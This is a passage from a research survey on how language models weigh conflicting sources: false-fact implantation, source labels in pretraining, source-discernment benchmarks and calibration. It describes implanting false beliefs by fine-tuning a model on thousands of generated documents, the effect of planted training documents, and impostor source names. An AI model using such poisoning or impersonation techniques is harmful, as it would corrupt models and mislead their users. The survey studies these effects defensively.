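A much larger experiment gives less reason to expect models to learn whom to trust. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false facts to Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, a language model wrote up to 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, all describing a world where the fact was true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They counted the model as believing a false fact if its behaviour fitted the claim, both when asked directly and in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven.

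Models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. More documents helped with claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and models gave up these claims more easily when challenged. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim was a good predictor of how well the training would work, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. This is roughly what Bayes' rule implies, with the original model's probability as the prior.

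Slocum and colleagues knew of the tag experiment and tested whether a document's apparent credibility affects how much a model believes it. They had a language model rewrite the documents in three ways: with well-known people and institutions, with believable invented ones, and with no affiliations. A model trained on the documents believed the false facts to about the same extent in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Belief depended more on whether the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly.

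The researchers also put a warning at the top of every document, saying that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version listed which parts were false. Both versions weakened belief in the most outlandish claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. The model could understand the warnings. When the researchers showed it a document and asked whether the text was trustworthy, it pointed to the disclaimer and recognized that the document was false.

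The researchers did succeed when they trained the model on conversations that stated the false fact, with an instruction to pretend it was true, and then removed the instruction for the test. The model no longer believed any category of false fact. The researchers suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents.

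Training on next-word prediction may explain why a warning alone does so little. After reading the warning, the model still has to predict several hundred words about ovens at 450°F, and it can do this well only by learning the details. The task doesn't require it to associate those details with the warning. Models do read hobbit stories without concluding that hobbits exist, presumably because so much other text discusses hobbits as fiction. If so, separate articles correcting a false claim might help more than a warning on the page that makes it, though this guess would need testing.

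### How both results can hold

The two experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the results. One is that Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their tags a track record, since the first stage repeatedly rewarded the model for using one tag's definitions and penalized it for using the other's. Slocum and colleagues did nothing similar for the institutions in their documents. The name of a famous university appears in careful reports, advertisements and hoaxes, so the name alone may predict little about whether a text is correct. Similarly, a tag that was right only half the time had no effect in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment.

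A second difference is the number of documents. Each alias in the tag experiment had a single definition, which the model saw ten times in the second stage. Slocum and colleagues used thousands of documents for each fact, and that many reports can overwhelm any difference in quality. If a hearer treats 2,000 reports as independent, and each has a likelihood ratio of just 1.01, together they multiply the odds of the claim by more than 400 million. The documents were far from independent, because one program wrote them all from the same description, but training has no built-in way to allow for that. Still, the number of documents is probably not the whole explanation. Switching to everyday language did lower belief on some tests, so those tests could have detected a large effect of the institutions if there had been one.

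Finally, the tags had a fixed position in a very short definition, whereas the institutions appeared within documents of several hundred words. The tags came first in the main experiment, and the effect also appeared when they came second, after the alias. A model may learn about a source more easily from a label in a fixed position.

A more recent result supports the track-record explanation. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned a model with eight billion parameters on documents about many false facts, each preceded by a special field that stated the fact. They then put new false facts in the field and questioned the model. The share of answers that accepted the new fact, without mentioning the field as its source, rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. A model can evidently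 learn to accept new claims from a field that has predicted the text after it thousands of times. But the experiment only tested claims that the model reads while answering, so it doesn't show whether the field would affect what a model learns in further training.

An experiment that combined the designs could decide between the explanations. It would use a large model and three invented publishers. In the first stage, one publisher's articles would agree with a set of questions and answers, another's would contradict them, and the third would not appear. (The third is there to see whether the odd result with the unseen tag recurs.) In the second stage, all three would make claims about new subjects, with between one and 10,000 articles for each claim. Some articles would carry the publisher's name on the first line, and others would mention it only in the text. The explanations predict different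 results for the publishers with good and bad records:

| Explanation | A few articles per claim | Thousands of articles per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | The model absorbs more from the publisher with the good record | It still does |
| Number of documents | The model absorbs more from the publisher with the good record | The gap disappears |
| Position of the label | A gap appears only when the name is on the first line | The same |

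A further trial should have the publishers contradict each other, with more articles from the worse one. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models settle such conflicts by how often each claim appears. Under Bayes' rule, frequency should count, but the weight of each report should depend on the quality of its source. One report with a likelihood ratio of 4 balances about 3.4 independent reports with a ratio of 1.5, and it outweighs any number of copies of a single weak report. If the model sided with the worse publisher whenever that publisher had slightly more articles, it would be counting claims and ignoring who made them.

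### Filtering out bad sources

Nearly all developers delete some bad sources before training, which is the most direct alternative to having the model learn which sources are good. Gao and colleagues compared this kind of filtering with training models on pages that had their web domain placed in front of the text. Keeping only the 70% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest raised a model's average score on ten tests from 55.7 to 56.0, while adding the domains raised it to 56.7. This understates what filtering can do, because the collection had already been filtered with the same classifier.

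Of the ten tests, TruthfulQA is the most relevant here because it measures how well a model avoids repeating common human falsehoods. The score rose from 35.2 to 37.8 with filtering and to 38.5 with domains. But training on 50% more ordinary text also raised it to 37.8, and the team trained each model only once, so these figures are weak evidence about which method makes a model more truthful.

Even a good filter will let some false documents through, but the experiment by Slocum and colleagues doesn't show that 2,000 of them would corrupt a model in pretraining, whether they got there by accident or someone planted them. The false documents in that experiment made up half of a short final round of training. In the Olmo 3 team's collection, which had 9.7 billion web documents after removing duplicates, 2,000 would be about one in five million. Scattered through years of web pages, many of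 which contradict them, they would presumably have much less effect.

Training on false documents can also make a model worse at judging things those documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger found that models fine-tuned in the usual way on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. This strengthens the case for filtering, but a developer who deletes every page promoting a herbal cure for diabetes leaves the model with less to go on when a user pastes such a page into a conversation. Keeping articles that quote and refute such claims would preserve some of that knowledge. The greater difficulty is that a well-written falsehood may pass a quality classifier like Olmo 3's.

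### Repeating good sources

Models are sensitive to how often a claim appears in training, so repeating a page gives its claims more influence. The Olmo 3 schedule, in which the best-rated 5% of pages appear seven times, has this effect whether or not anyone intended it as a judgement on truth. If one of those pages dates the footbridge's closure to 1987 and five ordinary pages give 1988, the first date will appear more often in training.

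Direct evidence that this makes models more accurate about disputed facts is hard to find. The closest is a trial in which Slocum and colleagues used fewer distinct documents but repeated each one more often, keeping the amount of training fixed. For the more plausible false facts, this worked about as well as using 40,000 different documents. For one of the outlandish facts, belief fell from 80% to 50% when they repeated 2,000 documents instead of using the full set. Repetition can therefore substitute for variety when a claim is already plausible, as readily for false claims as for true ones.

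A copy of a page adds no evidence, so repeating the page makes sense only as a crude way to give it more weight in training. In principle, a developer could estimate each source's reliability and repeat its pages in proportion to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. But the developer would need to know the ratios, and no one has shown that seven repeats give a page seven times the influence. Repeating a page also gives more weight to its mistakes, including those on subjects where its author is no expert.

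### Keeping source labels in the text

Labeling pages keeps both good and bad ones in the training data and lets the model tell them apart. It is fairly well established that labels can speed up learning. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels giving a quality score or a broad topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) attributes this to a lack of detail, finding that only fine-grained labels speed up training. Developers who hope a model will learn which sources to trust should therefore probably include the source's name in the label, as well as any quality score.

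A model that learns faster with source labels may not judge sources any better, though. Gao and colleagues suggest that labels could help the model learn to give priority to useful sources, or could just help it organize what it reads more neatly, without any sense of which sources are good. Their trial with scrambled addresses can't distinguish between these explanations. Scrambling removes the reputation that a name like Wikipedia already has, but the model can still learn during training which scrambled labels mark good sources, as it did with the random tags.

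Models trained this way associate addresses with different kinds of answers. Without worked examples to follow, Gao and colleagues' model scored 54.7% on a test of common sense. It scored 60.9% when the address of a trivia site was placed before the questions, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model could evidently give better answers than it gave by default. But addresses that the team made up for other tests also raised scores slightly, so a plausible name that anyone could type into a prompt can have some effect even with no track record behind it.

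*Steerable by Design* proposes supplying the label through a separate channel that the model can read but ordinary text can't write to. A few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt would then no longer push the model into writing like Reddit.

Questions whose answers differ between countries give a cleaner test of whether labels help a model choose between conflicting claims. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on English-language news, with or without each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked questions such as which agency publishes the census, and checked whether the model's preferred answer switched correctly when the country in the prompt changed. At three billion parameters, the model trained with labels switched correctly in 24.1% of cases, compared with 21.4% for the one trained without them. At one billion, the figures were 7.8%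 and 6.0%. So labels in training help a model match claims to sources, but most of the switching came from naming the country in the prompt. Because each answer is correct in some country, the experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn that one source is usually wrong.

Labels can also hurt performance. When Gao and colleagues kept them on every document, the average score without labels in the prompt fell to 50.3, well below that of ordinary training, so they leave labels out of the last tenth of training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels became worse at inferring a text's hidden features from a short passage. A model that always receives the source has less need to learn to guess it, but it must guess when a user pastes in a paragraph without naming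 its source.

Even so, when Gao and colleagues left the last tenth of the training text unlabelled, their method raised average scores at every model size tested, from 600 million to eight billion parameters. Similar labels can also help a model cite its training documents. A developer who already trains with labels could test for learned reliability with little extra work. They would collect questions on which two labelled sites disagree and someone has established the answer independently, then ask the finished model those questions without any label. If it tends to give the more accurate site's answer even where the other site's version appears more often in the training text, it has learned something about the sources as well as their claims.

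## Weighing sources that disagree when answering

A model that searches for the year a footbridge closed may find 1987 on one page and 1988 on another. It can consider which site deserves more trust, or it can examine what each page says, for example whether the date fits the flood that supposedly caused the closure. In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues called the capacity to evaluate what others tell us *epistemic vigilance*. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) explains that Sperber and colleagues distinguished vigilance about the source, or who is speaking, from vigilance about the content, or whether the statement is coherent. Checking a claim against what the model already knows is also vigilance about content.

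### Do models trust better sources more?

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called Learn2Discern and ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models. It rests on three rules, which they call axioms:

1. *Source discernment*: a model should change its answer more for a more reliable source.
2. *Truth discernment*: it should change its answer more when the new claim is closer to the truth than its own answer was.
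3. *Correct defense*: if its first answer was right, it should keep it.

Most of the 299 American chatbot users surveyed agreed with each rule. The last rule seems too strict, though, because a model that guessed the right number with little confidence would be reasonable to change it when a good source disagreed.

In one trial, the researchers might ask a model what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. Suppose the true survey figure is 30% and the model answers 50%. The researchers multiply the true figure by a third, a half, one, two or three, and attribute the result to one of 132 news sites. If they draw a factor of two, they tell the model that the site said the answer is 60, and ask what it thinks now. Suppose it answers 55. Two numbers describe the trial:

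size of the change = |50 − 55| = 5

improvement on offer = |50 − 30| − |60 − 30| = −10

The improvement is negative because the claim is further from the truth than the model's own answer. A model with good truth discernment would change its answer less in this case than if the site had said 30 (an improvement of 20) or even 15 (an improvement of 5).

The sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers took from a composite of several published sets of ratings. Across all the models, the size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The size of a change depends partly on the question's units, which could hide a real effect. But when the researchers compared only sites that made the same claim about the same question, the more reliable site produced the larger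 change only 51% or 52% of the time, counting ties as half.

Models might ignore reliability because they can't tell which sites are reliable, or because they can tell but don't use that information. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site from 0 to 1 before answering again. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with the outside ratings, so the models could identify reliable sites moderately well. The models' ratings correlated at 0.46 with how much they changed their answers, so they only partly followed their own judgment. Both figures come from trials in which the models rated the site first. When nobody asks for a rating, models probably use their judgment of the source much less, since the overall effect of reliability was so close to zero.

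The models may have been right to ignore the site's name, since a user who reports a site's figure is passing on hearsay, which a model might discount whatever the site. To test this, the researchers told two smaller models, GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini, either that they had searched the web and verified what the site said, or that they had found the claim as a search result. The correlation with reliability stayed between 0.00 and 0.04. The 2,000 trials for each wording were enough to detect a large improvement, but not necessarily a small one. The models had no real page to read under either wording.

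### Government agencies, newspapers and strangers

Models respond more clearly to the kind of source when they have no other basis for choosing between claims. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. One might be attributed to an invented government agency and the other to an invented social media user. The researchers measured how much the source names changed the probability of each answer. Eleven models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, and government agencies came first in the combined ranking. The models also gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

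This is compatible with the near-zero result for news sites. A model has no prior information about an invented person, so it can only use the source to choose between conflicting claims. A civil registry also differs from an anonymous user far more than one newspaper differs from another. Models may distinguish broad kinds of source without being able to distinguish a careful newspaper from a careless one.

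When Schuster and colleagues showed the models one social media user's table twice and a government agency's conflicting table once, the models reversed their ranking and preferred the user's version. The repeat shifted their preference by 30 points on average, while a matching table from a different user shifted it by 34. When a single table named both users in its heading, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded to how often the text appeared and very little to how many people supported it, which is nearly the reverse of how Bayes' rule treats copies.

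### Recognizing a bad source and using it anyway

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models whole documents to read. GPT-4o wrote the documents, which describe invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various sources, from Encyclopedia Britannica to fan fiction. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion. The instructions included a warning to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often three models failed when the untrustworthy source was fan fiction, either alone or paired with Britannica.

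| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only the story has the figure | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Give the encyclopedia's figure when the two conflict | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Keep the story's facts out of a summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. It almost always picked the encyclopedia's figure over the story's, so it could evidently tell the sources apart. Yet it repeated the story's figure when it had no other, and it included details from the story in nearly half of its summaries. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that every model could identify the better sources when asked directly. In one case, Gemini's reasoning included the point that fan fiction is not a factual source, but the summary it then wrote included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" found only in the fan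 fiction.

They also paired real Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted an invented detail that differed between the two, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini failed on 24% of these pairs, but the test counts "I don't know" as a failure. Gemini gave that answer 22% of the time, so it seldom adopted the unreliable version.

### Preferences for familiar names

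Some models favour particular publishers even when the text is the same. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) call this a *latent source preference* in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* They gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet labels and asked which story had higher journalistic standards, so a consistent choice could come only from the label. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences mostly ranked the outlets similarly.

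The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one story each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlet labels noticeably changed which stories the models chose. They were more likely to choose a right-leaning story when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Someone auditing only the models' choices could therefore mistake a preference for certain outlets for a preference for certain opinions.

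Preferring a well-edited newspaper to a gossip site may be justified, and Khan and colleagues don't claim that such preferences are always bad. But relying on a name works only if the name is genuine and the model recognizes it. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its X handle, presumably because it failed to connect the two. The researchers warn that an impostor could exploit the same weakness by using a name that resembles a trusted source's.

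Source preferences can also lead a model to pass over better results. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They examined pairs of results in which one met every requirement the other met, plus one more, and the model selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model tended to prefer and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, the model typically took the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it took the worse item 2% of the time. Choosing a hotel is different from choosing between conflicting dates, but the comparison shows that a site's name can outweigh what the page offers.

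### Track records and subject matter

Real people's reputations are a poor way to test whether a model can use a track record, because it's hard to know what the model has already absorbed about them. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, avoided this problem by inventing a village where two men, Oren and Teo, make a yes-or-no forecast about the river each week. In a log of their forecasts, one man was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Six models then rated how likely various claims were to be true, from 0 to 100, given which man endorsed them.

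By a Bayesian standard, if both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, a new forecast about the river should get about 90 when it comes from the better forecaster and 50 when it comes from the other, a difference of 40 points. The models' differences ranged from 15.5 points for Llama 3.3 to 41.1 for Qwen3.5. Some models therefore gave the log nearly its full weight, while others gave it less than half.

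Guan also had the men endorse explanations for local events. A summer fever might come from goat pens on the riverbank, or from the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the six models gave the natural explanations 18 to 30 points more when the better forecaster endorsed them. For the spiritual explanations, the difference was never more than 6 points.

One possible reason is that the models gave spiritual claims almost no chance from the start. GPT-5 rated them at about 5 when nobody endorsed them. But a hearer who applied the 18-in-20 record in full, as a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise a claim from 5% to 32%, and GPT-5's ratings differed by only 3.5 points. The explanation fits Qwen better, because its ratings started at zero. When Guan asked the models to answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist, Qwen used the record about equally for both kinds of claim, but four models still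 used it much less for spiritual ones.

It seems reasonable that skill at forecasting a river should count for little on the subject of ghosts, but less obvious that it should count for so much on the causes of a fever. Fricker's point that accuracy doesn't carry over reliably between subjects applies to fevers too. Llama hardly used the record except for new forecasts, which may be the more careful policy, but it gave the record too little weight even there.

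The better forecaster's account of his method also mattered. In some trials he said he read a marked post in the water, and in others he said a river spirit told him the level. Every model gave his word less weight on natural causes when he told the spirit story, by roughly 5 to 18 points, even though the log was the same. That is defensible, since crediting a spirit reveals something about how he judges causes. The spirit story added almost nothing to his authority on spiritual causes.

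Models can match a source to its subject when the speciality is well known. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. But matching can also mislead models. In another of Guan's experiments, they rated meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had found the physicist more credible, whereas the models mostly favoured the spiritual leader. Most models switched to the physicist when words such as "entropy" replaced the spiritual ones, but the statements were still meaningless, so neither speaker deserved to be believed. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so it is weak evidence of a general habit.

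### Checking what a source says

A model must judge the claim itself to follow the Learn2Discern rules on truth and on defending correct answers. The models differed widely on truth discernment, which can range from −1 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.25, so it tended to change its answer more when the claim would make the answer worse. GPT-5 scored 0.22 and kept 92% of its correct first answers. Across all the models, when they changed a wrong answer, they moved it in the wrong direction slightly more often than in the right one. However, the test is harsher than most of the web because four of the five factors produce a false claim.

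Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that models used new claims best on the question sets where their first answers were already most accurate. This is awkward for retrieval, because developers add search tools mainly to help with what models don't know. Someone who knows little about a subject is less able to notice an implausible figure and has to rely more on who the source is.

Some falsehoods, however, are detectable without knowing the subject, because the numbers contradict each other. Pradhan and Goley put such numbers into a workplace message thread. Four sources estimate a quantity, such as the share of customers that a company keeps, and the model has to produce one estimate. In the most relevant trials, one source disagrees with the other three. The researchers varied only whether that source gave its figure alone, with a plausible method, or with statistics that were either valid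 or impossible.

In one thread, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst says 49% and gives a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. With a sample of 2,400 customers, the interval should extend on either side of 49% by about

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2400) = 0.02

or two percentage points, which makes it 47% to 51%. The analyst's interval is more than 60 times too narrow. The researchers measured the dissenter's influence on the model like this:

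pull = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's figure − average of the others)

A pull of 0 means that the model's estimate matched the others' figure, and a pull of 1 means that it matched the dissenter's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's interval was suspicious and that "something seems off", but it still estimated 52% to 55%, a pull of about 0.86.

This was typical. Adding valid statistics to a plausible method increased the dissenter's influence, and adding impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. When the researchers asked for the most credible source instead of an estimate, models named the one with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, so they weren't simply drifting towards the most precise number. But they didn't accept everything that sounded technical, since a method that was wrong for the subject gave a source almost no more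 influence than a bare number.

When the researchers showed the models the dissenter's message alone and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They did less well on the other two flaws. Most caught an implausibly high correlation in a public health example, but GPT-5.4 usually missed it. In a marketing example, the p-value was smaller than the test could have produced, and no model caught this more than 23% of the time. The 74% figure combines all three examples, so part of it reflects flaws that the models couldn't reliably find.

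The retention example is therefore the clearest evidence that models fail to use an ability they have. In the thread, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible interval in only 12% to 29% of cases, and even when they did, they still endorsed the source about half to three-quarters of the time. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two of the models. The classifiers could usually tell valid statistics from impossible ones when a model read the message alone, but did barely better than chance when it read the thread. This suggests that the model often doesn't check the numbers, rather than checking them and ignoring the result.

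### Remedies and their side effects

Pradhan and Goley found that the easiest remedy, a general instruction to think critically, had little effect. They also tried telling the model to verify each source's statistics, and then giving it a checklist of the exact checks to make. The checklist was deliberately unrealistic, because its author had to know about the errors in advance. The table shows how strongly the dissenting source swayed the model, first with impossible statistics and then with valid ones.

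| Model | No extra instruction | Told to verify statistics | Given the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
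| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

The researchers conclude that the prompts made the models generally suspicious but not able to tell valid statistics from impossible ones. That fits most of the middle column, where the models usually discounted both about equally. But the conclusion seems too pessimistic about the checklist, which widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in every model. In GPT-5.4, the gap went from 0.10 to 0.28 with almost no loss of trust in the valid ones. Still, three models gave impossible statistics about as much weight with the checklist as without it, or more.

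Models find some of these flaws more easily when they see one source at a time, so a developer could have the model review each source before combining them. The developer would have to handle false alarms, because every model given the review prompt also criticized every valid message. A few lines of code would check something like the width of an interval more reliably than either approach.

Remedies aimed at the source have their own costs:

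| Remedy | Effect | Side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to rate the source first (Ashkinaze and colleagues) | Correlation with outside reliability ratings rises from 0.03 to 0.09 | Depends on the model's own ratings, which are only moderately accurate |
| Ask for a Bayesian update (Ashkinaze and colleagues) | Reliable sources count for more | The model changes its answer too readily and abandons more correct ones |
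| Tell the model not to favour any source (Khan and colleagues) | Little change | Sometimes strengthens the preference |
| Supply a missing fact, such as a price (Song and colleagues) | Choices of the preferred shop fall by 3 to 28 points | Works only if the fact is available |
| Say that the disfavoured shop is usually cheap (Song and colleagues) | Choices of the preferred shop fall by 7 to 23 points | Someone has to know the bias, and the statement may be false |
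| Train the model to ignore repeated text (Schuster and colleagues) | The effect of repetition falls by up to 79% | Tested on one small model, which lost some of its original preferences |

Asking for a rating is simple, and Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend it for systems that retrieve documents, but a correlation of 0.09 is still very low. Giving the model a better rating from outside might help more, if the model uses it sensibly. Khan and colleagues found that models consistently favoured journals with a higher citation index. They were much less consistent about an outlet's age, and reacted differently when the same age was given as a founding year ("established in") rather than as a number of years.

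When a page left out the price, models sometimes justified choosing a shop by saying that it usually had low prices. That is a sensible inference if the shop really is cheap and no better evidence is available. But in two of the five models that Song and colleagues tested this way, adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preference by only 3 or 4 points, so the missing price can't have been the main reason for their preference.

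A model shouldn't pick a side when its sources disagree about a question nobody has settled. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether answers acknowledge such disagreement. They split each answer into claims and counted those that at least one retrieved document supported and another contradicted. A claim that mentions both sides scores better, because a document counts as support if it backs part of the claim. On 100 contested questions, about 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4-Mini's answers were in conflict in this way. Two prompts that asked for balance lowered this to 50%, and the more insistent one made Qwen3-32B slightly worse.

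### Who rates the raters?

The reliability ratings in these tests are themselves testimony. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a composite of ratings from several groups, which broadly agreed about the same news sites but could share the same errors. A rating can still be useful if it is open to doubt, and it meets Fricker's more modest standard because it doesn't come from the newspaper itself. A developer can also check what the raters assessed and whether their ratings apply to the subject in question, since a news site's overall rating is weak evidence about whether it has the right teacher-to-pupil ratio for Angola in 1984.

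Ratings may also favour large institutions over little-known people. Schuster and colleagues point out that governments and other institutions can be captured by special interests, and that members of marginalized groups are sometimes more credible about their own situation than official accounts are. A model that always ranked a ministry above a resident would get such cases wrong.

Leaving out ratings wouldn't solve this, because models already favour well-known sources. Learn2Discern includes as many reliable obscure sites as reliable popular ones, so a model that used reliability properly would give obscure sites more credit than current models do. The greater danger is treating an unrated site as if it had a bad rating. Checking the content also helps, because a model can check an unknown author's arithmetic as easily as a ministry's.

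Training can introduce the same unfairness. Song and colleagues trained three models to choose the better of two products, which were labelled with invented shop names. One shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products met the user's requirements equally well. The models showed no preference when the better products were split evenly between the shops during training. It may be reasonable to favour a shop that has usually been better, but a new shop would lose most ties before it could build a record.

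### Are these results out of date?

None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so some of the failures may already be less common. The evidence is mixed on whether better models fail less. In Learn2Discern, truth discernment rose from 0.08 in GPT-4o to 0.22 in GPT-5, while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. Other comparisons of larger or newer models with smaller or older ones showed broadly the same pattern. In the SMeL Test, o3 was far better than GPT-4o at choosing between a good and a bad source, but worse at keeping the bad source out of a summary.

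A more capable model is probably better at noticing implausible claims, because that depends on knowledge and reasoning. But whether it knows that a particular newspaper is careless depends on what its training text happened to contain about that newspaper. Preferences for particular source names may even be stronger in newer models. In results from October 2026, Song and colleagues found that every model they tested, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, preferred some sites and avoided others. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences.

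That study covers shopping, hotels and papers, so it doesn't show whether the newest models weigh conflicting facts any better. A developer can test this by running Learn2Discern's public questions and sources on a new model. The most useful score compares sites that make the same claim about the same question, because a model can raise its other scores just by knowing more of the answers.

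## Setting confidence when the only evidence is what people say

After weighing pages that disagree, a model might answer that the footbridge closed in 1987 and state 70% confidence. A developer can check such figures only over many answers, and needs a way to score them.

### Measuring calibration

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite a strict definition of calibration from Philip Dawid. Applied to a model that attaches a confidence p to each answer, it requires

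P(answer is right | p = t) = t, for every t

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, give formulas for two common scores. Let pᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *Brier score* is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The *binned calibration error*, usually called expected calibration error or ECE, sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence. It then averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, counting each bin in proportion to its number of answers n_b:

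ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in bin b − share right in bin b|

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Sum of squared errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |

The Brier score is 2.05 / 10 = 0.205, and the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.7, its calibration error would have been 0, but its Brier score would have been slightly worse, at 0.21. A uniform 0.7 matches the model's overall accuracy, but it doesn't help a user find the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

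A model also gets its best expected Brier score by stating its real confidence. If an answer has probability q of being right, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Random guessing among four options, with a stated confidence of 25%, gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. But the questions were spatial puzzles, calculations, the exact words of books, and details nobody could be expected to know, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a certain day. None of these categories targets subjects on which most writers are wrong, so a good score is little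 evidence about how a model handles popular errors.

### Calibrated to the text but not to the facts

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this should leave the model roughly calibrated, because training would already have raised or lowered any whole group of probabilities if that improved prediction. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 fit this argument. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The correct answers to these questions presumably agree with most of what people have written, so a model calibrated to the text was also close to calibrated to the facts.

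Setting confidence by the share of writers who agree is misleading when most of them are wrong. Suppose that for each of ten questions, 70% of the relevant passages repeat the same popular error and 30% give the right answer. A model that matches these proportions gives the error a probability of 0.7 each time. If it always gives the answer it rates more likely, it is wrong on all ten questions, with 70% confidence in each answer.

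| What the answers are compared with | Share that match | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages drawn at random, over many draws | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| The facts | 0% | 0.7 | 0.49 |

More text of the same kind wouldn't help, since it would only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise.

An ordinary calibration test could also miss the problem. Suppose those ten questions are part of a test of 100, and the model states a confidence of 0.7 every time and gets 70 right. Its overall calibration error is 0, even though it was wrong on all ten questions that have a popular error. A developer should therefore score questions with a known popular error separately.

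### What happened to TruthfulQA

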